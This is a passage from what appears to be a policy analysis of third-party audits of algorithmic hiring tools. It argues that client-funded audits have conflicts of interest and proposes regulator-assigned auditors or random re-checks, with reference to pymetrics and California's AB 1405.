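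At pymetrics, researchers with access to individual records found disparities that the earlier company-funded audit was not designed to test for. An auditor's client should therefore not be the only one to decide what the audit tests.

Of these safeguards, having a regulator assign auditors and pay them from a common fund removes the incentive most directly, but none of the laws in the table provides for this. A regulator that finds this too ambitious could instead give a second auditor the original records for a random sample of audits. If an auditor got one audit in five wrong, rechecking ten of its audits would have about an 89% chance of exposing at least one error.

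California's registered auditors will have to keep the documents needed for such a check, but AB 1405 provides for investigations only after someone reports a violation.
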